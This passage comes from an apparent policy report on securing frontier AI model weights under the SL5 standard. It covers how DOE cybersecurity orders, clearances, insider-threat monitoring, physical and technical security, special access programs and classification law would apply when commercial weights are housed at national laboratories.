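The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. The disclosure form is modeled on the SF-86, the questionnaire for federal clearance applicants, but the company can check the answers only against sources that a private employer may legally use. Thiergart and colleagues call the scheme the strongest approximation of a clearance program that a private company can feasibly run, but doubt that it is strong enough. They also leave open how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether companies can carry out the monitoring in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

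The March text's Red Zone rules also create a practical problem. Every office with access to the isolated network is a Red Zone, where at least two authorized people must be present at all times and only SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort. Most researchers would therefore need either SenL-5, the level meant for custodians of the weights, or an escort throughout the working day.

The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* contains a revised version of the screening control that refers instead to people with unescorted access to weight enclaves, who should be a much smaller group. It also makes the private scheme one of two options. The other is a formal partnership in which the government investigates employees and decides who is suitable. The Task Force considers the partnership stronger but notes that it may need new legal authority.

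According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a June 2026 presidential memorandum directs the Pentagon, DOE and the intelligence agencies to partner with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models, which could include help with personnel vetting. DOE laboratories already have federal investigations and clearances for their own staff, so they start well ahead of a private company in vetting.

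### What the draft asks of AI chips

An AI server pairs accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, with an ordinary host processor that runs the operating system and feeds them data. If the host can read an accelerator's memory, anyone who takes over the host can copy the weights. Confidential computing, which RAND already asks for at SL4, addresses this risk.

The draft requires the accelerator to protect itself even when an attacker controls the host. The weights arrive encrypted, and the accelerator decrypts them only after blocking the host from the part of memory it will use for its calculations. It encrypts any data that has to leave before restoring the host's access. Data that travels between accelerators must also be encrypted. Each chip has a secret key installed at the factory, which it uses to prove its identity and show which firmware (the low-level software that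 controls it) it is running. It runs only firmware signed by the manufacturer and other code with an approved signature.

In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial chips fell short of the draft standard. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code checking depend on a protected area in the host processor, so a flaw in that processor could undermine both. Chip makers' threat models also leave out physical attacks, but the draft requires tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, including the computing cores and the accelerator's memory.

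Even when all code is signed, an attacker who controls the host might extract the weights by running approved operations in an unintended order. In Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, the chip's firmware guards against this by checking the sequence of operations as well as each operation. Another remedy is to merge many operations into a few larger programs and verify that these cannot leak data, alone or in combination. A company could take the second approach without the chip maker's help, but its software would become more complicated.

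Buyers can't add most of these features later. Chip makers have to design them in before production, which takes years, so the draft tells companies to negotiate while the design is still open. Even then, companies would depend on the manufacturer, because someone who altered a chip in the factory could bypass every protection on it. The draft therefore calls for tamper protection throughout design and production, and for tests on a sample of chips before the buyer accepts delivery.

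The finding about Blackwell may not apply to newer hardware, including the Vera Rubin platform that NNSA has chosen for Los Alamos, but the general problem was still a subject for research in July. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from that month, describes confidential computing as insufficient protection for weights in highly sensitive national security settings and proposes dedicated hardware to guard them. Thiergart and colleagues do not assume that suitable accelerators will be ready in time for SL5.

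### Impact Level 6 and the missing mapping

The Department of Defense uses Impact Level 6 (IL6) for cloud services that handle information classified as Secret. According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, an unfinished online tool, IL6 combines four sets of requirements: FedRAMP High, CNSSI 1253 (the rules for choosing controls on national security systems), an overlay for classified information, and a set of additions called FedRAMP+. If two conflict, the one listed later takes precedence.

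The full SL5 standard is supposed to build on IL6. In March the SL5 Task Force promised a detailed mapping between the two in future revisions, and in its June update it repeated the promise without supplying the mapping. The catalog is a step toward that mapping. It starts from IL6, changes some selections and adds new controls. It also has four optional additions, including ones for a company that distrusts its construction firm or treats AI as an insider threat, but two of the four are still placeholders.

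The mapping would help DOE as well as AI companies. DOE's classified systems are national security systems, so they follow some of the same rules that IL6 is built on, and a finished mapping would show which SL5 controls those rules already cover. Until it is published, an IL6 authorization is evidence that a system has a good starting point, but not that it meets SL5.

A laboratory that only wants to run a finished model may not need all of the Task Force's design. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes SL5 facilities that protect trained models in use through strict partitions, mathematical verification and data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. It recommends these centers for national security and emergency response. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024, but according to the new study, organizations can build these centers now with proven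 technology.

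## DOE cybersecurity orders and the authorization of classified systems

A laboratory may not run a classified computer for DOE until a federal official has authorized it. That official follows several layers of rules, from an act of Congress down to a plan for the individual site. The upper layers set the procedure and a few firm requirements, and people at the lower layers decide much of the rest.

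### From federal law to a site's plan

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 is the general law on federal cybersecurity and defines which computers count as national security systems. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which the Department of Defense chairs, sets separate rules for those systems. *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), traces the committee to a 1990 presidential directive. The committee's most relevant documents here are Policy 22, on managing cybersecurity risk, and Instruction 1253 (CNSSI 1253), on rating a system and choosing its security controls. The director of the NSA is the "National Manager" for these systems and can order agencies to deal with a particular threat.

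DOE carries out these rules through Order 205.1D, the cybersecurity order it approved on April 30, 2024. Under the order, DOE's chief information security officer maintains a plan for the whole department. Each departmental element, meaning a major DOE organization such as NNSA, must write its own plan or adopt another element's. The contractor that runs a laboratory then writes a plan that fits its element's guidance.

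NNSA also has its own directive, *SD 205.1, Baseline Cybersecurity Program* (2017), which combines DOE and CNSS requirements into one program. It was written to supplement a DOE order that DOE has since replaced twice. In 2022, GAO recommended that NNSA promptly finish a planned revision and then review the directive at least every three years. NNSA agreed. According to GAO, NNSA moved its target date from April 2023 to October 2023 and then to December 29, 2024, because revising the directive and getting the changes approved was more complicated than it had expected. NNSA's directives site lists the 2017 version as current. If that listing is up to date, the weapons laboratories work under a directive seven years older than DOE's current order.

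Rules also reach a laboratory slowly because they have to pass through its contract. All of Order 205.1D took effect in the University of California's contract to run Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory on April 15, 2025, almost a year after DOE approved the order. Under the order's contractor requirements, a new or revised external policy must also go through DOE's and the contractor's review process before compliance becomes mandatory. So a new CNSS instruction could apply to federal agencies for some time before a laboratory has to follow it. Once the rules apply, a contractor that breaks those on protecting Restricted Data can face a civil penalty under the Atomic Energy Act.

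Order 205.1D appears to be still in force. Fermilab's contract list, with changes as late as August 18, 2026, still includes it. This evidence is indirect, since a contract can keep an old order after DOE cancels it, but the list had just been updated with new versions of several other orders. DOE's page for 205.1D lists the version it replaced and no successor.

The 205.1 series of orders began in March 2003. The Department of Energy (2006) replaced the first order with 205.1A, under which senior managers each wrote a cybersecurity plan for the programs they ran. National security systems had a separate manual until May 2011, when *DOE O 205.1B* (2011) cancelled it along with four other manuals and put classified and unclassified systems under a single order. The new order introduced a risk management approach that considered security, cost and mission effectiveness together. The Department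 of Energy (2019) then issued 205.1C, whose stated aim was to delegate risk management to "the lowest appropriate level," a phrase the 2024 order repeats.

### Which requirements apply to classified systems

Order 205.1D covers everything from public websites to weapons computers, and much of its text has little to do with a classified cluster. It requires encrypted connections to DOE websites and protected lookups of internet addresses. Attachment 2 covers only flaws that the public finds in DOE's internet-facing systems. Someone who reports a flaw should get an acknowledgment within three business days and an initial assessment within seven, and DOE promises not to take legal action over good-faith testing. By April 30, 2026, this reporting program was due to cover every website and online service that DOE produces for public use.

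The program excludes national security systems, so classified systems get no help from the outside researchers who find many of the flaws in ordinary deployed software. DOE has to find those flaws with its own staff and invited testers.

Attachment 3, about three pages long, contains the requirements specific to national security systems. It requires compliance with CNSS rules and, for intelligence systems, with the Intelligence Community's directives. Every national security system must have multifactor login and must encrypt data both in storage and in transit. The encryption must use NSA-approved methods, and officials may not authorize a new system without them. DOE must also keep an inventory of its cross-domain solutions, the devices that pass data between networks with different classifications. These devices would matter a great deal for protecting model weights because they are among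 the few places where data can leave a classified network.

Attachment 3 also requires DOE to report any known or suspected compromise to the National Manager. Site staff report cybersecurity incidents and losses of classified information to the responsible federal security authority and to NNSA's Information Assurance Response Center, which monitors traffic through the firewalls of the nuclear weapons complex.

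Some of the general requirements apply to both kinds of system, including a move toward "zero trust," a design in which no user or machine gets access merely because it is already inside the network. The order's long-term goal is for every application to have its own defenses, as if anyone on the internet could reach it. Under Attachment 3, DOE's elements must also include zero trust in their plans for national security systems. Zero trust would help even on an isolated network, because an intruder or dishonest employee who got onto it would face further barriers.

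### Authorizing one cluster

When a weapons laboratory wants to run an AI model on a new cluster for Secret Restricted Data, its contractor appoints a security officer for the system, and the laboratory follows a series of steps based on NIST's risk management framework.

Staff first record the cluster's classification level, Secret. They then rate, under CNSSI 1253, the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality (someone reads the data), integrity (someone changes it) or availability (the system stops working). The only ratings are low, moderate and high. A weapons cluster might rate high for confidentiality and integrity but moderate for availability, because a laboratory can recover more easily from a week without the computer than from the theft of a design. Like the classification level, these ratings measure potential harm rather than the strength of the likely attacker.

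The ratings determine a starting set of controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalog, which the SL5 standard also draws on. The overlay for classified information then adjusts that set. DOE's order also imposes some measures directly. The table pairs several of these measures with the catalog's controls on the same subject, though the order itself does not give control numbers.

| What DOE's order requires | Related control in SP 800-53 |
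|---|---|
| Login with two or more factors that resists phishing | IA-2, Identification and Authentication |
| Encryption of stored data | SC-28, Protection of Information at Rest |
| Encryption of data in transit | SC-8, Transmission Confidentiality and Integrity |
| The fewest privileges each user and program needs | AC-6, Least Privilege |
| A notice at login that the government may monitor all use | AC-8, System Use Notification |
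| Attempts by authorized testers to break in | CA-8, Penetration Testing |

Next, the laboratory tailors the set of controls to the machine. The system can inherit some controls from the site, such as guards or a shared login service, but the authorizing official has to make sure that they are appropriate and effective. Sharing controls saves money and probably makes them more consistent, but protections that depend on the same service would not pass RAND's test for independent layers.

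The laboratory can also propose changing a control. For example, the order calls for attack-detection software on every endpoint, meaning each computer or device on the network. Operators of a large cluster might argue that running it on thousands of processors would slow their calculations, and offer to watch the login machines more closely instead. They could also add protections, such as RAND's output limit, which the order permits but does not require. The order does require staff to know the normal pattern of data flows so that they can spot an unusual transfer. It also asks for software that recognizes sensitive content and blocks it from leaving, but only as the technology becomes available and the element makes it a priority.

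Assessors then test whether the controls work, and the laboratory records the problems in a plan of action and milestones, which lists weaknesses with the steps and dates for correcting them. The permitted ways for a site to handle a vulnerability are to fix or reduce it by a deadline in its element's plan, add it to this list, or write an acceptance-of-risk letter. The cluster can therefore go into service with known flaws if the authorizing official agrees.

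The authorizing official reviews all this and decides whether to authorize the system. The order defines authorization as a decision to let the system operate and "to explicitly accept the risk" to the agency, other organizations, individuals and the country. The official must document the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the controls are in place, and tell the appropriate people about it. A second official may also have to sign. DOE covers leaked signals, listening devices, protected cables and wireless equipment in a separate technical security order, and the responsible program authority must accept in writing any risk in these areas that the site has not removed.

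The laboratory continues to monitor the cluster after it starts operating. The element updates its register of cybersecurity risks every quarter, and staff test the incident and outage plans every year. Under the order, the authorizing official decides whether a change to the cluster is significant enough to require a new authorization. Loading an AI company's weights onto an already authorized cluster could be such a change, since it would give some attackers a new reason to break in.

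### How much officials can decide for themselves

The head of each departmental element sets its tolerance for risk, chooses its authorizing officials and decides how far they may delegate. For the weapons laboratories, that head is NNSA's administrator. DOE's chief information officer sets standards for these delegations and can withdraw one that violates them. Authorizing officials need relevant experience or training and must complete a DOE course within 60 days of taking the job.

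An official who is not satisfied with a system can still grant a conditional authorization, which lets the system operate while the laboratory fixes specified problems. Under the order, the conditions should allow enough time for the work, but there is no maximum period. Once the laboratory has met the conditions, it gets an unrestricted authorization for the rest of the term.

The official can also extend an expiring authorization for up to one year. The laboratory must give one of seven reasons. Some involve retiring the system, for example by moving its work to an already authorized cloud such as NNSA's new Secret Restricted Data cloud. Others are administrative, such as a new DOE competition for the system's contract or contract problems that have delayed the security assessment. A system with a delayed assessment can stay in use, but the laboratory must keep its security documents up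 to date and complete the assessment within the year.

Exceptions are harder to get for classified systems than for others. In general, an authorizing official can waive a security control if the site's plan provides for it. But only the head of an agency can exempt a national security system from multifactor login or encryption, under a process set out in a presidential memorandum. A site that wants an exemption from a CNSS rule has to follow CNSS's own process. These requirements are probably the firmest in the order, because a local official cannot waive them to meet a deadline.

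The testing requirements are much more flexible. The order requires "red team" exercises, in which testers imitate real attackers, on a "frequent basis." Each DOE element decides which systems need them and what "frequent" means, and reports the results to the authorizing official. The order sets no minimum interval and does not specify how skilled the testers must be. An element could comply by testing every month with the kind of elite outside team that RAND requires at SL3, or by doing much less.

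### What an authorization certifies

There is a good case for giving officials this much freedom. DOE's systems differ so much that a uniform checklist would waste effort on some and miss important risks on others. Rules for public websites do little for a network with no outside connection, and a supercomputer may need a different arrangement of defenses from an office laptop. Someone who knows the system and its work can judge this better than someone writing rules for the whole department. The process also makes a particular federal employee accountable for the decision.

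The same freedom makes an authorization hard for outsiders to interpret. It means that an official found the remaining risk acceptable given the system's mission, not that the system would stop an OC5 attacker or any other attacker on RAND's scale. The order requires DOE to identify and consider threats, so an official could insist on protection against the most capable states, but the order does not require it.

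An authorizing official answers to the head of the element, who is also responsible for getting the element's work done. This arrangement may encourage sensible tradeoffs, but it could also make it difficult for the official to delay an important project. DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments provides some check because it oversees the cybersecurity program independently of the officials who run it.

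An AI company considering putting its weights on a DOE cluster would learn more from the supporting documents than from the authorization itself. The security plan would show which controls the laboratory changed, and the list of weaknesses would show what it had yet to fix. The company would also want to know which threats the authorizing official considered when accepting the remaining risk.

GAO's 2022 audit gives some evidence of how well NNSA and its seven site contractors manage cybersecurity risk in practice. It compared their documents with six basic risk management practices. For conventional information technology, which includes supercomputers, GAO found that NNSA had fully implemented four of the six and its contractors three. Both fell short on continuous monitoring because their strategies lacked elements that NIST recommends. GAO concluded that they did not fully understand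 the state of their own cybersecurity and were less able to respond to new threats.

GAO scored management practices as they stood in May 2022, so its audit does not show that anyone could have broken into a classified cluster. The weakness it found is still serious for this system of authorization, because an official accepts risk based on what is known at the time, and only monitoring can show when that judgment is out of date. NNSA planned to correct the problem through its revised cybersecurity directive, whose completion it repeatedly postponed.

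GAO also found that three of the seven contractors did not believe their contracts required them to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity, although NNSA's directive makes them responsible for it. NNSA issued guidance in December 2022 that spelled out this duty, and GAO recorded that the agency had added it to its annual contractor evaluations. As of January 2024, a recommendation that the directive also require third-party checks of contractors' and subcontractors' security measures remained open, pending the directive's revision.

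## Clearances, buildings, removable media and special access programs

An official who authorizes a classified computer also relies on the site's guards, the walls of the machine room and the people who hold its keys. The main rules for these are in Order 470.7, the general security order that DOE approved in August 2026 to replace eight older ones. DOE describes it as a move from uniform rules to decisions based on the risk at each site.

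Most of the detail is now in each site's security plan, which the contractor writes and a federal official must approve. Within the limits of federal regulations, the plan covers locks, vault construction, searches at entrances and exits, and prohibited articles. DOE does not publish these plans, so outsiders know that a laboratory must have a rule on vaults but not what the rule is. Until each laboratory's contract changes, two laboratories may be following different versions of the rules.

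An approved plan has the force of a DOE order, and DOE can fine a contractor for violations that involve classified information. *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), a DOE rule that adds expiry dates to many regulations, would end the procedures for those fines in July 2027 unless DOE extends them. DOE was to withdraw the rule if it received significant objections by June 29.

### Investigation and continuous vetting

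A Q clearance requires the same kind of background investigation as a Top Secret clearance. The applicant completes the SF-86 questionnaire, and investigators check records and interview people who know the applicant. DOE then decides whether to grant access. Its *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2016) revised the regulation that governs this decision.

The government used to reinvestigate people with the highest clearances about every five years. Continuous vetting runs automated checks of criminal, financial and other records all the time, and an alert can prompt a review. DOE should therefore learn of an arrest or a large debt much sooner. The checks are less useful against an employee who spies for a foreign intelligence service, since a careful spy may leave no trace in those records.

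If a contractor's work requires classified information, the company itself needs a facility clearance and a favorable finding on foreign ownership, control or influence. RAND's SL4 requirement that companies vet their investors has a similar purpose.

### Monitoring people who already have access

The Department of Energy's *Insider Threat Program* (2024), Order 470.5A, covers contractors' employees as well as federal staff. Each site has a working group that includes people from counterintelligence, personnel security, physical security, cybersecurity and human resources. These groups are meant to combine clues that mean little on their own. For example, personnel staff might know that an employee has suddenly become rich, while cybersecurity staff know that he has been moving unusual files. The groups report serious cases to a central Analysis and Referral Center, and counterintelligence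 staff decide first whether a case is theirs.

The order also requires DOE to monitor what users do on every national security system. The monitoring software must be able to record keystrokes, capture screens and save the full content of applications, including data that users import or export. It must also be able to track a file after someone renames or moves it ("file shadowing") and send an alert when a user takes a prespecified action.

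The center monitors classified systems connected to DOE's wider network. On a separate system, such as an isolated AI cluster, the site does the monitoring with software the center has approved and reports what it finds. Local officials approve the triggers for alerts after consulting lawyers. A laboratory could set an alert for any unapproved program that opens the weights, but the order does not specifically require one.

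This monitoring probably works better on someone at a desktop computer than on a program running across thousands of processors. A screen capture might show only the command that started the program. Administrators may also be able to interfere with monitoring software on machines they control. Uneditable logs on a separate network, as at RAND's SL4, would help, but Order 470.5A does not require them.

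The 2024 order is meant to improve a program that had struggled. According to HSToday, independent reviewers found that organizational barriers and weak support from senior leaders had kept the official in charge from using the job's powers. The order assigns duties and funding more explicitly, but that doesn't show whether senior leaders now support the program.

### The Human Reliability Program and computer administrators

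People who work with nuclear explosives or large quantities of weapons-usable material need a clearance and must also pass additional checks for anything that might impair their judgment or reliability. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* sets out these checks.

Everyone in the program must have a Q clearance and be recertified at least every 12 months. Each year a supervisor reviews the person's conduct, medical staff carry out an examination that includes an interview with a psychologist, a manager evaluates the results, and DOE reviews the security file. Participants take a written psychological test at the start and every third year. They also take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year, and anyone who fails to appear within two hours of being notified counts as having refused the test. Candidates must not have used a hallucinogen in the previous five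 years. Some positions also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph.

Members of the program must report their own medical conditions and worrying behavior by other members. A supervisor who reasonably believes someone is unreliable must remove that person from the work immediately. DOE resolves any doubt against the individual, and it can refuse certification even if it settled the same concern in the person's favor when deciding on a clearance.

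The program does not automatically cover people who administer classified computers. Three of its four job categories concern nuclear explosives, their components or the most sensitive quantities of nuclear material. An administrator might fall into one of these by running a system that protects such material, but not merely by having full control of a weapons laboratory's supercomputer.

The fourth category is broader, covering other positions that could "significantly impact national security" or cause "unacceptable damage." The regulation defines "unacceptable damage" in nuclear terms, such as a detonation or the theft of material, so a case for including an administrator would have to be based on the impact on national security. A site's senior federal manager, or the official who runs the program there, could nominate the position, but a more senior official, such as NNSA's administrator,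 would have to approve it.

Before making a nomination, the site must analyze the risks of the position. If stricter physical or administrative controls are practicable and would make the designation unnecessary, the site must use them instead. For example, if one administrator could copy a whole model alone, the laboratory might have to require two people to approve each copy before it could argue that the administrator belongs in the program. Order 470.7 also directs contractors to enroll as few people as they can.

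DOE could therefore extend the program to administrators, though its rules discourage doing so. The regulation does not list individual positions, so it does not show whether any site has already done this. RAND's SL4 requires a comparable program on top of other controls, while DOE's is meant for cases where other controls are not enough.

An extension would also need some changes to procedure. When a supervisor removes someone, the regulation requires the site to keep that person out of the areas that hold nuclear material. It does not mention passwords or remote logins, which would matter more for an administrator.

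The Department of Energy's 2026 rule on expiry dates set the regulation to expire five years after July 13, 2026, unless it is extended.

### Security areas, guards and ICD 705 rooms

DOE protects different parts of a site to different degrees. Classified work usually takes place in a limited area, which only authorized people may enter freely. It may contain vault-type rooms, with strong locks and alarms, where staff can leave classified material outside a safe. Nuclear material requires further barriers. The most sensitive quantities belong in a material access area, which must be inside a protected area.

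Classified work does not depend on these nuclear barriers. According to the Department of Energy (2017), its headquarters had limited areas, vault-type rooms, rooms for SCI and special access programs, and areas with TEMPEST protection, but no protected areas or material access areas. A classified computer at a nuclear weapons laboratory may likewise be in a building without the barriers that surround plutonium.

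RAND's SL5 requires several armed guards to protect the machine room at all times, which Order 470.7 does not guarantee. The order requires training, fitness standards and site-specific rules on deadly force, but it leaves the number and location of guard posts to a risk-based decision. Its stated focus is nuclear material that could do great harm, though a cluster may benefit from guards who are there mainly to protect something else.

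Rooms for intelligence are more standardized. The order requires rooms for SCI and special access programs to follow federal policy, which for SCI means ICD 705. An Intelligence Community official approves the design before construction and accredits the finished room. A construction security plan controls who may work on the building and how materials reach it, because a listening device is easier to hide in an unfinished wall.

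Holding Secret Restricted Data does not by itself require a machine room to meet ICD 705. A laboratory might build the room to that standard anyway, perhaps to allow intelligence work there later. An AI company that wants SL5's physical protection would learn more from the room's accreditation than from the classification of the data inside.

### Leaked signals, bugs, cables and wireless devices

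Order 470.6 covers attacks that get around a computer's normal connections. The Department of Energy calls protection against these attacks technical security, which includes the four activities in the table.

| Activity | What it is meant to prevent or find |
|---|---|
| Technical surveillance countermeasures, which include bug sweeps | Hidden microphones and other surveillance devices, and weaknesses that would help someone install them |
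| TEMPEST | Interception of signals that equipment leaks |
| Protected distribution systems | Tapping of cables that carry unencrypted classified data through less secure areas |
| Wireless security | Risks from fixed or mobile wireless devices in or near areas where people handle sensitive information |

The public part of the order does not show how strong these protections are. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE O 470.6, Technical Security Program*, three of the order's attachments are for official use only and its annex is classified. NNSA also has its own restricted directive. A public summary, *SD 470.6, Technical Security Program*, describes the directive's purpose as protection from "the most advanced technical adversaries." This is unusually close to RAND's way of defining security by the attacker, but outsiders can't see what NNSA does to achieve that purpose.

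TEMPEST protection also depends on where the equipment is. A Defense Department checklist, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026), calls for considering such measures at every site outside the continental United States but only at selected sites inside it. Where they are necessary, a certified specialist must carry out the assessment. DOE's restricted rules may be stricter, but a laboratory in New Mexico does not necessarily have the shielded racks in the draft SL5 standard just because its computers are classified.

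TEMPEST protection against leaked signals is worth having for encryption keys, however large the model weights are. If an attacker could recover one bit per second from a machine's radio emissions, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 500,000 years, but copying a 256-bit encryption key would take a little over four minutes. The attacker would also need a copy of the encrypted weights, which could come from a stolen backup drive.

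A device installed the day after a bug sweep may stay until the next one. Continuous radio monitoring can shorten the time a device goes undetected, though it may miss one that stores recordings and transmits nothing. Such a device might pick up passwords or conversations but not the weights.

### Removable drives

Order 470.7 has no specific rule on classified removable media, disabled ports, diskless workstations or two-person transfers. The contractor must protect classified material under federal regulations and describe its procedures in plans that DOE approves. The information security order that 470.7 replaced may also still apply through a laboratory's contract. An outsider therefore cannot learn how the weapons laboratories control their drives from any single current DOE rule.

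Under a common measure called accountability, each drive has a number and a responsible custodian, and staff record every transfer and regularly count the drives. DOE has used the term "accountable classified removable electronic media" for drives controlled this way. Counting can reveal that a drive is missing, but not that someone copied a drive and put it back, so an inventory protects weights only if the laboratory also controls the machines that can read the drives.

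Laboratories can use software to disable the ports that accept portable drives. This doesn't damage the computer, but an administrator may be able to reverse it, so RAND's SL5 requires that the ports be physically removed or disabled. Diskless workstations have no internal storage and load their programs and files from a central server, so someone who steals one gets no stored data. A user could still photograph the screen, but at 5,000 one-byte characters per screen, 250 GB of weights would fill 50 million screens.

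These measures help much less in the machine room, where the weights have to be stored. Staff there replace failed drives and make backups, and a failed drive may still contain readable data. Encryption helps if the key is stored somewhere else. A laboratory also needs to treat discarded parts as classified until it has destroyed them, and to search people on their way out. The search would have to be very thorough, because a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte.

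Under a two-person transfer rule, one employee prepares the data and another reviews it before it leaves the system. The reviewer needs the skill and time to examine it. Encrypted or compressed weights can look much like any other file of numbers, so a hurried reviewer might approve them based on the file name. RAND's SL5 limit on the storage capacity of each device would reduce the damage from such a mistake. Incoming files need checking too, because an isolated system still gets software updates, which could contain malicious code.

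Order 470.7 distinguishes between an infraction and a violation. Leaving a classified drive unlocked would be an infraction if nothing had been lost or compromised. If the drive disappeared, or someone suspected that an unauthorized person had copied it, that would be a violation, and the laboratory would have to report it to the federal official responsible for security. Detection is therefore important, because a laboratory that cannot detect copying might record a theft as an infraction.

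### Who can create a special access program

Executive Order 13526, the main presidential order on classification, allows only a few officials, including the secretary of energy and the secretary's principal deputy, to create a special access program. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that specific information is exceptionally vulnerable or faces an exceptional threat, and that normal access rules are not enough to protect it.

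DOE Order 471.5 governs special access programs and is easy to confuse with the insider threat order, 470.5A. According to the Department of Energy's *Special Access Programs* (2022), only authorized personnel may read the order. The executive secretary of an oversight committee administers these programs for both DOE and NNSA. Order 470.7 does not list 471.5 among the orders it cancels, which suggests 471.5 is still in force.

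DOE does not authorize informal substitutes for special access programs, such as "Limited Access" or "Controlled Access" programs. A laboratory director worried about an AI model could restrict it to people with a need to know, but could not set up a private version of a special access program. DOE also divides nuclear weapon data into categories called Sigmas under a separate order, and a Q clearance alone does not give access to all of them.

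Since Order 471.5 is not public, the Defense Department's published rules are the best available guide to how a special access program usually works. They do not bind DOE, whose practice may differ. The Defense Department distinguishes between acknowledged programs, whose existence it may confirm, and unacknowledged ones, whose existence is itself protected. The budget details, technology and methods of an acknowledged program can still be secret.

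To join a special access program, a person must already have a suitable clearance. Someone in the program nominates them and explains what the job requires, and an official decides whether to approve access. The new member then receives a briefing, signs a program-specific agreement and goes on an access roster. Security officers can use the roster to check who may enter a room or attend a meeting. Someone who has the same clearance but is not on the roster has no right to know what happens there. The officers remove people from the roster when they no longer need access.

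The Defense Department also requires approved facilities for these programs, built largely to ICD 705 standards. Computers need an authorization that covers the program's information, and a general authorization for Secret data would not be enough. For an AI laboratory, this could mean a separate cluster, or at least a strictly separated part of one, with administrators who are on the roster.

### What special access would add for model weights

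The clearest gain from a special access program is that fewer people could reach the weights. A company has to enforce RAND's SL3 caps on access through its own rules, while a special access program has a roster and officials whose job is to control it. The roster might still be too long, since the designation does not set a maximum. It also has to include people who maintain the cooling system or repair the storage if they could reach the weights without an escort.

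The program can also conceal the security design. An attacker who does not know the building, the type of encryptor or the guards' schedule has to spend time finding out, and may be detected while trying. This should help even against a state with a large budget. Concealment protects a big AI cluster less well than a few documents, because the cluster's heavy electricity use and supply of identifiable chips are hard to hide. If the government has announced the machine, as it did with Mission and Vision at Los Alamos, a program can hide what runs on it more easily than its existence.

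Secrecy also has drawbacks for security. Fewer outside experts can examine the design and find its mistakes, and the operators may become too confident in a system that few people have tried to break. A program can address this by adding a skilled test team to the access roster, but this does not happen by default.

A special access program does not by itself limit how much data may leave the cluster or make an AI chip's hardware trustworthy. A commercial accelerator has the same flaws in a special access facility as in an ordinary data center, although an attacker may find them harder to reach. The program's managers may go beyond the normal safeguards, so they could add an output limit or require a verified chip. An AI company would need to see those requirements in writing before relying on them.

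### Compartments and research ideas

Special access has a stronger advantage when the secret is a research idea, a category RAND covers in its separate 2026 scale for algorithmic insights. An output limit that would delay the theft of weights for months does almost nothing to protect an idea. A ten-page description of a new training method might take up 30 kilobytes as plain text, so RAND's SL5 cap of 50 GB a month would let more than 1.6 million such descriptions through.

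Compartments limit what each person knows. One group might know how a company prepares its training data while another knows how it changed the model's architecture, and only a few people would know how the two fit together. An employee who betrayed the company could then reveal only part of the method. Soundproof rooms and bug sweeps make more sense for protecting these ideas than for protecting terabytes of weights, because a microphone can capture an idea in full.

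Measures that protect a model's weights may not protect the ideas behind it. An interface that lets hundreds of researchers test a model without reading its weights may keep the weights safe, but those researchers can still learn from one another how the model was made. Keeping those methods secret would require a smaller group or stricter divisions within it.

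## When a commercial model's weights come under DOE protection

The US government classifies information because of who controls it or what it is about, not merely because it is dangerous. A company's model might be unclassified even if it could help someone attack a power grid. A weak model fine-tuned on old warhead data would probably have to stay inside a weapons laboratory. Whether DOE's clearances and isolated networks protect a set of weights depends on the weights' legal status and where each copy is.

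### The two legal tests

Executive Order 13526 sets four conditions for classifying National Security Information. An official with classification authority must make the decision. The US government must own or control the information, or have produced it or paid someone to produce it. The information must belong to a listed category, such as weapons systems or scientific matters related to national security. The official must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

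A frontier model might well satisfy the conditions on category and damage, so the main obstacle is the requirement of government ownership or control. The order defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information. An agency doesn't gain that authority by being a company's largest customer or by threatening to regulate it.

The Atomic Energy Act treats all data on its nuclear subjects as Restricted Data, whoever produced or owns it, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment it exists. In 1979 the government used the act to get a court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper printed similar material, so the appeals court never decided how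 far the act applies to information that private citizens work out for themselves.

The act is powerful but narrow. A recipe for a lethal virus is not Restricted Data, however many people it could kill.

### Four cases

The table shows how both tests apply to a commercial model kept by its company, two versions of that model inside a laboratory, and a model the government trains itself.

| Weights | National Security Information? | Restricted Data? |
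|---|---|---|
| Commercial model kept by its company | No, unless the government owns or controls it | Only if it contains data on the act's nuclear subjects, and the law on this is unsettled |
| Same model on a classified network | Probably not, though the laboratory protects its copy as if it were classified | Same answer as for the company's copy |
| Copy fine-tuned on Restricted Data | Possibly, but the nuclear data already settles its treatment | Very likely |
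| Model the government trains | Yes, if an official finds that it meets the other conditions | Very likely, if the training data included Restricted Data |

Weights that a company keeps are private property and usually a trade secret. Stealing a trade secret is a federal crime, with heavier penalties if the theft benefits a foreign government. Information qualifies as a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. This standard doesn't depend on how strong the likely attacker is, and a company at SL2 could probably meet it.

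Such a model could conceivably contain Restricted Data anyway. It might combine scattered facts from public sources into something DOE considers a weapon design. Even then, it isn't clear whether the weights themselves would be secret or only the answer they produced.

Installing the model on a classified network doesn't change its weights, so the laboratory has the same information that the company has on its own servers. Classification applies to information, not to one copy of it, so if an official declared the laboratory's copy Secret, the company's copies would logically have to be Secret too. The company could then no longer sell access to the model. The laboratory can avoid this problem by giving its copy the same guards, monitoring and access rules as everything else on the network, without the model becoming classified. Similarly, staff normally treat a drive that they have connected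 to a classified system as classified until someone reviews it.

Ordinary use doesn't change the weights either. If a scientist types Restricted Data into a prompt, the laboratory has to protect the prompt, the answer and any saved conversation accordingly, but the weights remain as the company delivered them.

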